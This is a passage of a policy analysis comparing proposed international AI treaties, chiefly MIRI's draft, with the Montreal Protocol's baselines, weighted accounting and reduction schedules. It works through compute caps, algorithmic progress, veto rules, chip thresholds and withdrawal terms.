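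Scher and colleagues call research restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea". Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and according to the commentary, penalties may need to be severe. In the United States, it is still unsettled whether the government may treat privately created information as secret from the start. A 1979 case about an article on the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped it. The ban would also hold back useful applications, since a better general training method often helps a medical model as much as a chatbot.

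Enforcement relies on the small number of people involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures would be much less effective if AI systems did the research. The draft lets existing models keep running, and developers already report that these models speed up their work.

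### Lowering the cap instead

Aguirre would not restrict research, but would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. The agency could also raise the limit if safety could be assured, for instance by provable guarantees. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and concedes that if the most capable systems followed that trend, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

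Aguirre's high starting point gives the agency more room to lower the cap. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 after a little over six years to remain as strict as it was at the start. MIRI's cap would have to fall to 10^22, its present threshold for monitoring, after about four years. Repeated cuts could therefore support Aguirre's aim of gaining time, but they could not maintain a halt for decades without eventually restricting ordinary computers.

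Under Miotti's treaty, the parties would hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. His proposed agency would be responsible for adjusting them once it existed. Until then, the conference would have to make any changes, but the articles on revision do not specify how many states must agree.

| Proposal | Who can change the limits | What a change needs |
|---|---|---|
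| Miotti | Yearly conference reviews them; a future agency adjusts them | No voting rule in the revision articles |
| Aguirre | International agency | Discussion with the signatory states |
| If Anyone Builds It | Agency, overseen by an executive council | A majority of council members voting |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body, overseen by the United States and China | No veto from either government |

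### A cut that one government opposes

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes to the thresholds through its director-general. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general may immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China, the council's first members, can each veto it.

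Suppose tests show that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can do much of the work of an AI researcher. On 1 March the director-general lowers the cap from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23. One of the two governments supports the cut, but the other objects because its companies have planned larger runs. On 31 March the cap returns to 10^24.

The government that wanted the cut could still get nearly the same effect. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need its inspector's approval, so it could reject every new run above 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The other government would probably retaliate by refusing runs too, but that would slow training further.

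This protection does not extend to the other limits. If the council blocked a cut in the Monitored Threshold from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, no inspector could refuse runs between those figures. A temporary cut in the cluster size from 16 to 8 would have little effect even while it was in force. Governments must give 14 days' notice before any AI chips are moved, and the draft allows 120 days for the original consolidation, so the rule could lapse before most of the newly covered chips had been moved.

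Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, but it makes tightening them just as hard. Better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained under the same cap without any government agreeing to it, so a government that blocks a necessary cut gets much the same result as one that wins a higher cap. The parties to the ozone treaty, by comparison, can tighten existing controls by a vote that also binds the states that opposed the change.

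A better rule for an AI treaty would keep an emergency cut in force until both governments agreed to lift it. Each government would then worry about a director-general who favoured the other, so the treaty might limit the size of any single cut. The draft should also specify whether a veto can end a change before the thirty days are up, and whether the director-general may reissue the same change on the thirty-first day.

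The technical body also needs evidence that a cut is necessary. Article XIII lets it test models from declared training runs, and Scher and colleagues hope these tests will reveal progress made despite the bans. But declared runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques. If developers obey that rule, their models will show little of what researchers have discovered in secret, and the body will have to depend more on whistleblowers and intelligence services.

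### An ageing chip unit

NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, and data centres will eventually replace it. The unit based on it would remain usable, because the MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent by a fixed speed. Even if nobody owns an H100 in 2035, sixteen H100-equivalents will be the same computing speed as they are now.

As chips get faster, fewer of them will make up those sixteen units. Aguirre equates roughly 1,000 H100s with about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, which he prices at about $5 million, or $50,000 each. That implies 10^16 operations per second for each B200. The tenfold advantage over the H100 is probably due partly to comparing different number formats. If the B200's speed is for 4-bit numbers, its TPP is 40,000, which makes it about 2.5 H100-equivalents. An owner could then keep six B200s undeclared, but a seventh would bring the total speed to over sixteen units. The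 six would cost about $300,000, compared with about $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025.

The cost of a given performance has fallen by about 30% a year, according to the same study that Aguirre cites on image recognition. If that continued, the cost of sixteen units would fall as follows:

- 2025: $500,000
- 2027: $245,000
- 2030: $84,000
- 2035: $14,000

Sixteen units would take just as long to reach the training cap if chips became cheaper. But lower prices weaken MIRI's argument that the registration rule would hardly affect individuals, since many more people can afford $14,000 than $500,000. Owners would have good reason to ask for a higher limit at the same time as better algorithms gave inspectors reason to want a lower one.

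The restrictions on chip research are partly meant to slow this process. Scher and colleagues also want them because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a hidden data centre harder to find. But the draft lets monitored factories keep producing chips, and a ban on new designs would not stop existing chips from getting cheaper. Article VI allows the Executive Council to limit yearly production, which could keep prices higher, though the stated purpose of the limit is to prevent a country from stockpiling chips before it leaves the treaty.

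## Comparing the drafts with the ozone treaty's baselines and schedules

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Each member country calculates how much of these chemicals it produces and consumes in a year, and must cut those amounts by fixed dates, measured against a past year. None of the AI drafts works this way, although several of their provisions resemble parts of the treaty.

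### Adding up the chemicals

A tonne of one chemical can destroy far more ozone than a tonne of another. The treaty therefore gives each chemical an ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which compares the damage from a tonne of it with the damage from a tonne of CFC-11. The original text of UNEP's *Article 3*, on the website of the United Nations Environment Programme, sets out the calculation:

**production = sum of (tonnes of each chemical produced × its ODP)**

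**consumption = production + imports − exports**

Imports and exports carry the same weights. A country does the calculation separately for each group of chemicals. CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) belong to different groups, so a country can't make up for using too much halon by cutting CFCs.

Suppose a country dealt in two CFCs in 1986, CFC-11 with an ODP of 1.0 and CFC-113 with an ODP of 0.8.

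| | CFC-11, tonnes | CFC-113, tonnes | Weighted total, ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000 |
| Imported | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Exported | 0 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Consumed | 11,000 | 3,000 | 14,000 + 1,000 − 1,600 = 13,400 |

The treaty limits the weighted total, so the country can choose which chemical to cut. If it cuts CFC-11 by one tonne, it can use another 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. Its industries can therefore start with the uses that are cheapest to replace.

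From 1993, exports to countries outside the treaty no longer reduced the exporter's calculated consumption. If half of the exported CFC-113 in the example went to such a country, the exporter's consumption would be 14,200 ODP-tonnes instead of 13,400.

The treaty's members later used the same accounting for climate warming. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many CFCs and barely affect ozone, but they warm the climate. The current version of UNEP's *Article 3* weights HFCs by global warming potential and expresses the total in carbon dioxide equivalent.

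### The 1986 baseline and the first cuts

The original version of UNEP's *Article 2* used each country's 1986 total as its baseline. It began with a freeze, followed by two cuts to CFCs. The last column applies these steps to the example.

| Yearly limit from | Consumption, share of 1986 | Production, share of 1986 | Example country's consumption limit, ODP-tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100% | 110% | 13,400 |
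| July 1993 | 80% | 90% | 10,720 |
| July 1998 | 50% | 65% | 6,700 |

Countries could use the extra production only to supply developing countries' basic needs or to concentrate manufacturing in fewer plants. The 1987 text required a freeze on halons about three years after the treaty took effect, but no cuts.

Governments agreed the treaty in September 1987, after the 1986 baseline year had ended, so companies couldn't raise their country's baseline by producing more. The one exception let a country add the output of plants that were already under construction or contract, if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. The country had to finish the plants by the end of 1990 and keep its yearly consumption to 0.5 kilograms per person. Governments with large data centres under construction would probably ask for a similar clause in an AI treaty.

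### Developing countries and later revisions

Article 5 of the Protocol allowed developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person to delay the controls by ten years. Later decisions gave developing countries separate baselines. For the pesticide methyl bromide, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set the baseline at their average consumption from 1995 to 1998, excluding quarantine and pre-shipment treatments. The members met in December 1995, with three years of that period left, so a country could raise its baseline by using more methyl bromide in those years.

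Panels of experts regularly assess the science, technology and economics of the controls. Members can then adjust the ODP values or the size and timing of the cuts. Under the original rules, they must try to reach consensus, but if that fails they can adopt a change by a two-thirds vote, provided that the countries in favour account for at least half of total consumption. The decision binds every member, normally six months after official notice, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it again.

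Members have changed both the weights and the schedule in this way. The 1995 meeting lowered methyl bromide's ODP from 0.7 to 0.6. An earlier decision, which the US Marine Mammal Commission reprints in its compendium of treaties, replaced the two original CFC cuts. Its first limit was 150% of the 1986 level for the eighteen months from July 1991 to December 1992, which kept the yearly rate at 100%. Further revisions reduced developed countries' limit to 25% from 1994 and to zero from 1996, apart from essential uses, whereas the 1987 schedule would have allowed them 80% of the 1986 level in 1996.

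### The two approaches compared

The MIRI draft is the fullest of the AI texts, so the table uses it for the comparison.

| Element | Ozone treaty | MIRI draft | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common unit | ODP-tonnes | H100-equivalents for chips, FLOP for training | Close: both let inspectors add up unlike items |
| Weighting by harm | Ozone destroyed per tonne | Computing speed | Weak: speed does not show what a chip is doing |
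| National annual total | Production and consumption, for each group of chemicals | None for training; an optional limit on total chip production | Weak: the training cap applies to each run |
| Baseline year | 1986 at first, later years for some chemicals and countries | None | Absent: the caps are fixed numbers |
| Stepwise reduction | Freeze, then percentage cuts | Ban from the first day | Absent: only registration and monitoring might come in phases |
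| Differential treatment | Later deadlines and separate baselines for developing countries | Same caps everywhere; lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites | Weak: a delay anywhere would leave room for a banned run |
| Exemptions | Some essential uses, quarantine treatments | Medicine, vehicles, safety tests and others, case by case | Partial: both depend on purpose, but purpose is harder to check in AI |
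| Trade with non-members | Restrictions on trade in the chemicals | Presumption against selling them AI chips or the equipment to make them | Close: both make staying outside costly |
| Revision | Expert assessment, then a vote that binds all members | Technical body proposes; the United States and China can each veto | Partial: both separate technical changes from amendments |

The trade rules are similar enough that AI negotiators could learn from the ozone treaty's experience. Scher and colleagues present the right to own and make chips as a reason to join. Their draft also requires sellers to get permission before selling non-members advanced chips that are not designed for AI. A non-member could still rent AI chips over the internet from a monitored data centre in a member country, though they say the coalition could ban this too.

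A tonne of CFC-11 does about the same damage whoever releases it, but the danger from an H100 depends on whether it is used to translate letters or to train an illegal model. TPP, the measure of chip speed behind the H100-equivalent, is the same in either case. A real equivalent of ODP would weight each operation by the danger it adds, and nobody knows how to calculate that weight. The weight would also have to rise as algorithms improved, whereas a tonne of CFC-11 destroyed about as much ozone in 1998 as in 1986.

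Copying the ozone treaty's voting rule would not necessarily solve the AI draft's veto problem either. If decisions needed the support of countries with at least half of the world's AI computing capacity, any country with more than half could block them alone. If no country had that much, the others could outvote either the United States or China, which might make both countries less willing to join.

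### One run or a country's yearly total

The ozone treaty applies its limits to a country's annual total because the damage accumulates. If ten factories each release 100 tonnes of a chemical, they harm the ozone layer as much as one factory that releases 1,000. The MIRI draft instead caps each training run, because the cap is meant to guard against what one very capable model could do.

The draft does not limit the total amount of training a country does. A country could do 100 runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a total of 9 × 10^25, without breaking the cap of 10^24 FLOP per run. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could refuse, but the draft sets no total at which they must. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers could do any number of separate runs without approval.

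A national total would have the opposite problem, because it would allow very large single runs. Suppose a country performed 10^27 FLOP of training in its baseline year and the treaty halved its allowance. It could use the remaining 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a single run, which is about as much as the largest runs of late 2025 and 500 times MIRI's cap. A limit on each run is therefore better for preventing superintelligence.

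National totals would make more sense for harms that grow with the amount of AI in use, such as job losses or electricity consumption. A government worried about these harms might want to limit how many chips a country runs, regardless of model size. The book-site draft has the same per-run limits as MIRI's. Miotti also sets thresholds for individual systems, with no baseline year, national total or percentage cuts.

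The MIRI draft's closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's production limits is the optional limit on yearly chip production in *Article VI*. It would allow replacement of old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The article gives no starting figure, national shares or timetable. Negotiators could add all three and use a past year's production as the baseline, so that manufacturers could not raise their allowance by building more chips during the talks.

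### The treaties that the drafters cite

Scher and colleagues base their monitoring and enforcement on arms-control and non-proliferation treaties. They mention the Montreal Protocol only once, as a case in which the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to carry out a treaty. MIRI's summary does not list the protocol among the main precedents.

Scher and colleagues cite three treaties in support of numerical caps. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, is the best match for the training cap. It restricted the size of each explosion but not the number of explosions, and the MIRI draft treats training runs the same way. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads, a purpose similar to their own.

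They use the other two treaties as examples of limits set below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, which it listed by name. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each side had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

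Both treaties have features the AI draft leaves out. The Washington treaty limited the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each navy. START set national totals, with intermediate ceilings after three and five years and final ones after seven. A drafter who wanted national totals or a timetable could therefore find precedents in the MIRI draft's own list.

Scher and colleagues say that a precedent shows governments can agree to a measure and carry it out, but not that the measure would work for AI. The comparison with warships is also loose. Inspectors can count battleships in a harbour, and a navy needs years to replace one it has scrapped, while a company with enough chips can repeat a training run in weeks.

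### Stages without percentages

MIRI's path to the treaty starts with joint promises, continues with notice of major training runs and leads to negotiated limits. An appendix to the paper divides the path into six stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would also exchange confidential yearly reports on important AI systems, covering hardware and the location and capacity of data centres. The agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. Members would then work on making superintelligence safe and, in the sixth stage, develop it with the resulting safeguards.

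Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it as such. Cooperation increases with each stage, but the permitted size of a training run does not fall gradually. Developers would go from no agreed ceiling in the third stage to one of 10^24 FLOP in the fourth. The paper's separate timetable for registering chips, from the first day to the second year, phases in the monitoring but leaves the training ban unchanged.

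Other proposals also lack a timetable like the ozone treaty's. Miotti's yearly conference and Aguirre's international agency could lower their caps as algorithms improved, but neither author sets dates or percentages. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the Existential Risk Observatory's outline, under which a pause would begin when AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. That could happen at any time, or never, so companies would have no date to plan for.

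### Would a baseline and schedule suit AI?

A schedule would make it easier for governments to join. A company with a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have to stop most of its frontier training on the day MIRI's ban took effect. If the treaty began with a freeze at the largest run anyone had completed, the same company would at first give up only larger runs. Governments could test their inspections while the limits were still loose, and industry would have time to adapt. Members might later agree to much deeper cuts than they accepted at the start, as the ozone treaty's members did.

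Starting from a measured quantity would also let negotiators avoid arguing over which absolute number is safe, because they would only have to agree on what had already happened. The measurement would need some care, since developers keep many of their training totals secret and different counting rules produce different totals. Separate national baselines would reward the countries that had trained the largest models, a problem that a single worldwide baseline for the size of a training run would avoid.

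MIRI's main objection would be that one violation is enough to cause disaster. In their notes on *Article I*, Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a partial success that probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. They consider a single superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The ozone treaty can tolerate some failure because every tonne of ozone-depleting chemicals that a country avoids releasing helps, even if another country cheats.

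This argument rules out a ten-year delay for developing countries. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The argument is less decisive against a freeze. MIRI judged in 2025 that the frontier models of the time were not dangerous in the way it was worried about. If that was right, a limit at the size of those models would be safe at first, as long as training methods did not improve.

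The main difficulty is that algorithms improve. The figures below assume a starting run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a ceiling that halves every year (much faster than the 1987 ozone schedule), and algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, the estimate MIRI uses.

| Years after the freeze | Ceiling, FLOP | Worth in FLOP with the methods of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
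| 1 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 9 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^28 |

After nine years the ceiling would be slightly below MIRI's cap, but a developer could train a model as capable as one that used 38 times the original maximum. The ceiling would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep the most capable permitted model at the same level. Restrictions on research could slow algorithmic progress, but a schedule would then depend on them as much as MIRI's fixed cap does.

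Percentage cuts would not work well for chips either, at least if their purpose were to give other countries time to respond to a breakout. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that kept its chips might be able to break the agreement and build a superintelligence quickly. At 50% of its 8-bit speed, a cluster of 1 million H100s could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Halving the cluster would extend the run to about twelve days. The run would take a year if the country kept only about 16,000 chips, a cut of more than 98%.

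Members of the ozone treaty eventually cut CFCs to almost nothing, but manufacturers had found substitutes. AI chips have no substitute that would keep existing services running. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down chip production and destroying the existing stock. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others a longer warning. They decided the longer warning was not clearly worth the loss, because they think inspectors can track the chips and check how owners use them.

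A treaty aimed at superintelligence should therefore set an immediate limit on each training run. An ozone-style baseline would be better suited to limiting yearly chip production. If governments would accept only a gradual start, freezing the size of training runs would be better than having no limit during negotiations. They would need to agree on steep later cuts in advance, because a slow schedule could allow more capable models every year while appearing to tighten.

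### When the limits should end

The ozone treaty aims to eliminate most of the chemicals it covers, so its members do not need to decide when to allow them again. Most of the AI drafts are meant to impose a halt that lasts until developers can build more powerful systems safely, so the drafts need a way to raise the limits later.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how eight sets of international agreements end, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None specified criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly covered a member that wanted to leave early.

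Finke proposes raising the training cap in stages as members meet agreed conditions. A good condition should track the actual risk, be easy to verify, leave governments enough independence and have a successful precedent. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but the danger may be no smaller when that date arrives. Companies that expected the limits to end could also spend the final years preparing to train much larger models.

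A council of safety experts could judge the danger more directly. But its members might weigh extinction against unemployment differently from the governments that appointed them, and a government might refuse to join if the council's verdict were binding. Finke recommends a fixed first period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for allowing development to continue. That gives researchers time to find better tests, but governments would have to sign before they knew what the tests would be.

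The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping its limits until there is progress in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project to build more advanced systems. They leave the exact conditions open and do not put them in the treaty's articles. Members would review the agreement every three years, but permanently raising the cap would require both the United States and China to agree.

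The two proposals also differ on how a country may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, mainly so that members can respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. MIRI requires twelve months, during which the departing country must give up its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. Without such terms, a country that left with 100,000 H100s could complete a run at the cap in under three hours, but a government might hesitate to join a treaty that includes them.

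If members decide to relax the limits, smaller steps would let inspectors test more models along the way and would make it less likely that a single increase went far past the point of danger. Nine doublings would take the cap from 10^24 FLOP to slightly more than the largest runs of late 2025, whereas three tenfold increases would take it to twice that size. Even small steps are safe only if people can still contain the first model that proves dangerous, because inspectors can test a model only after a developer has trained it.
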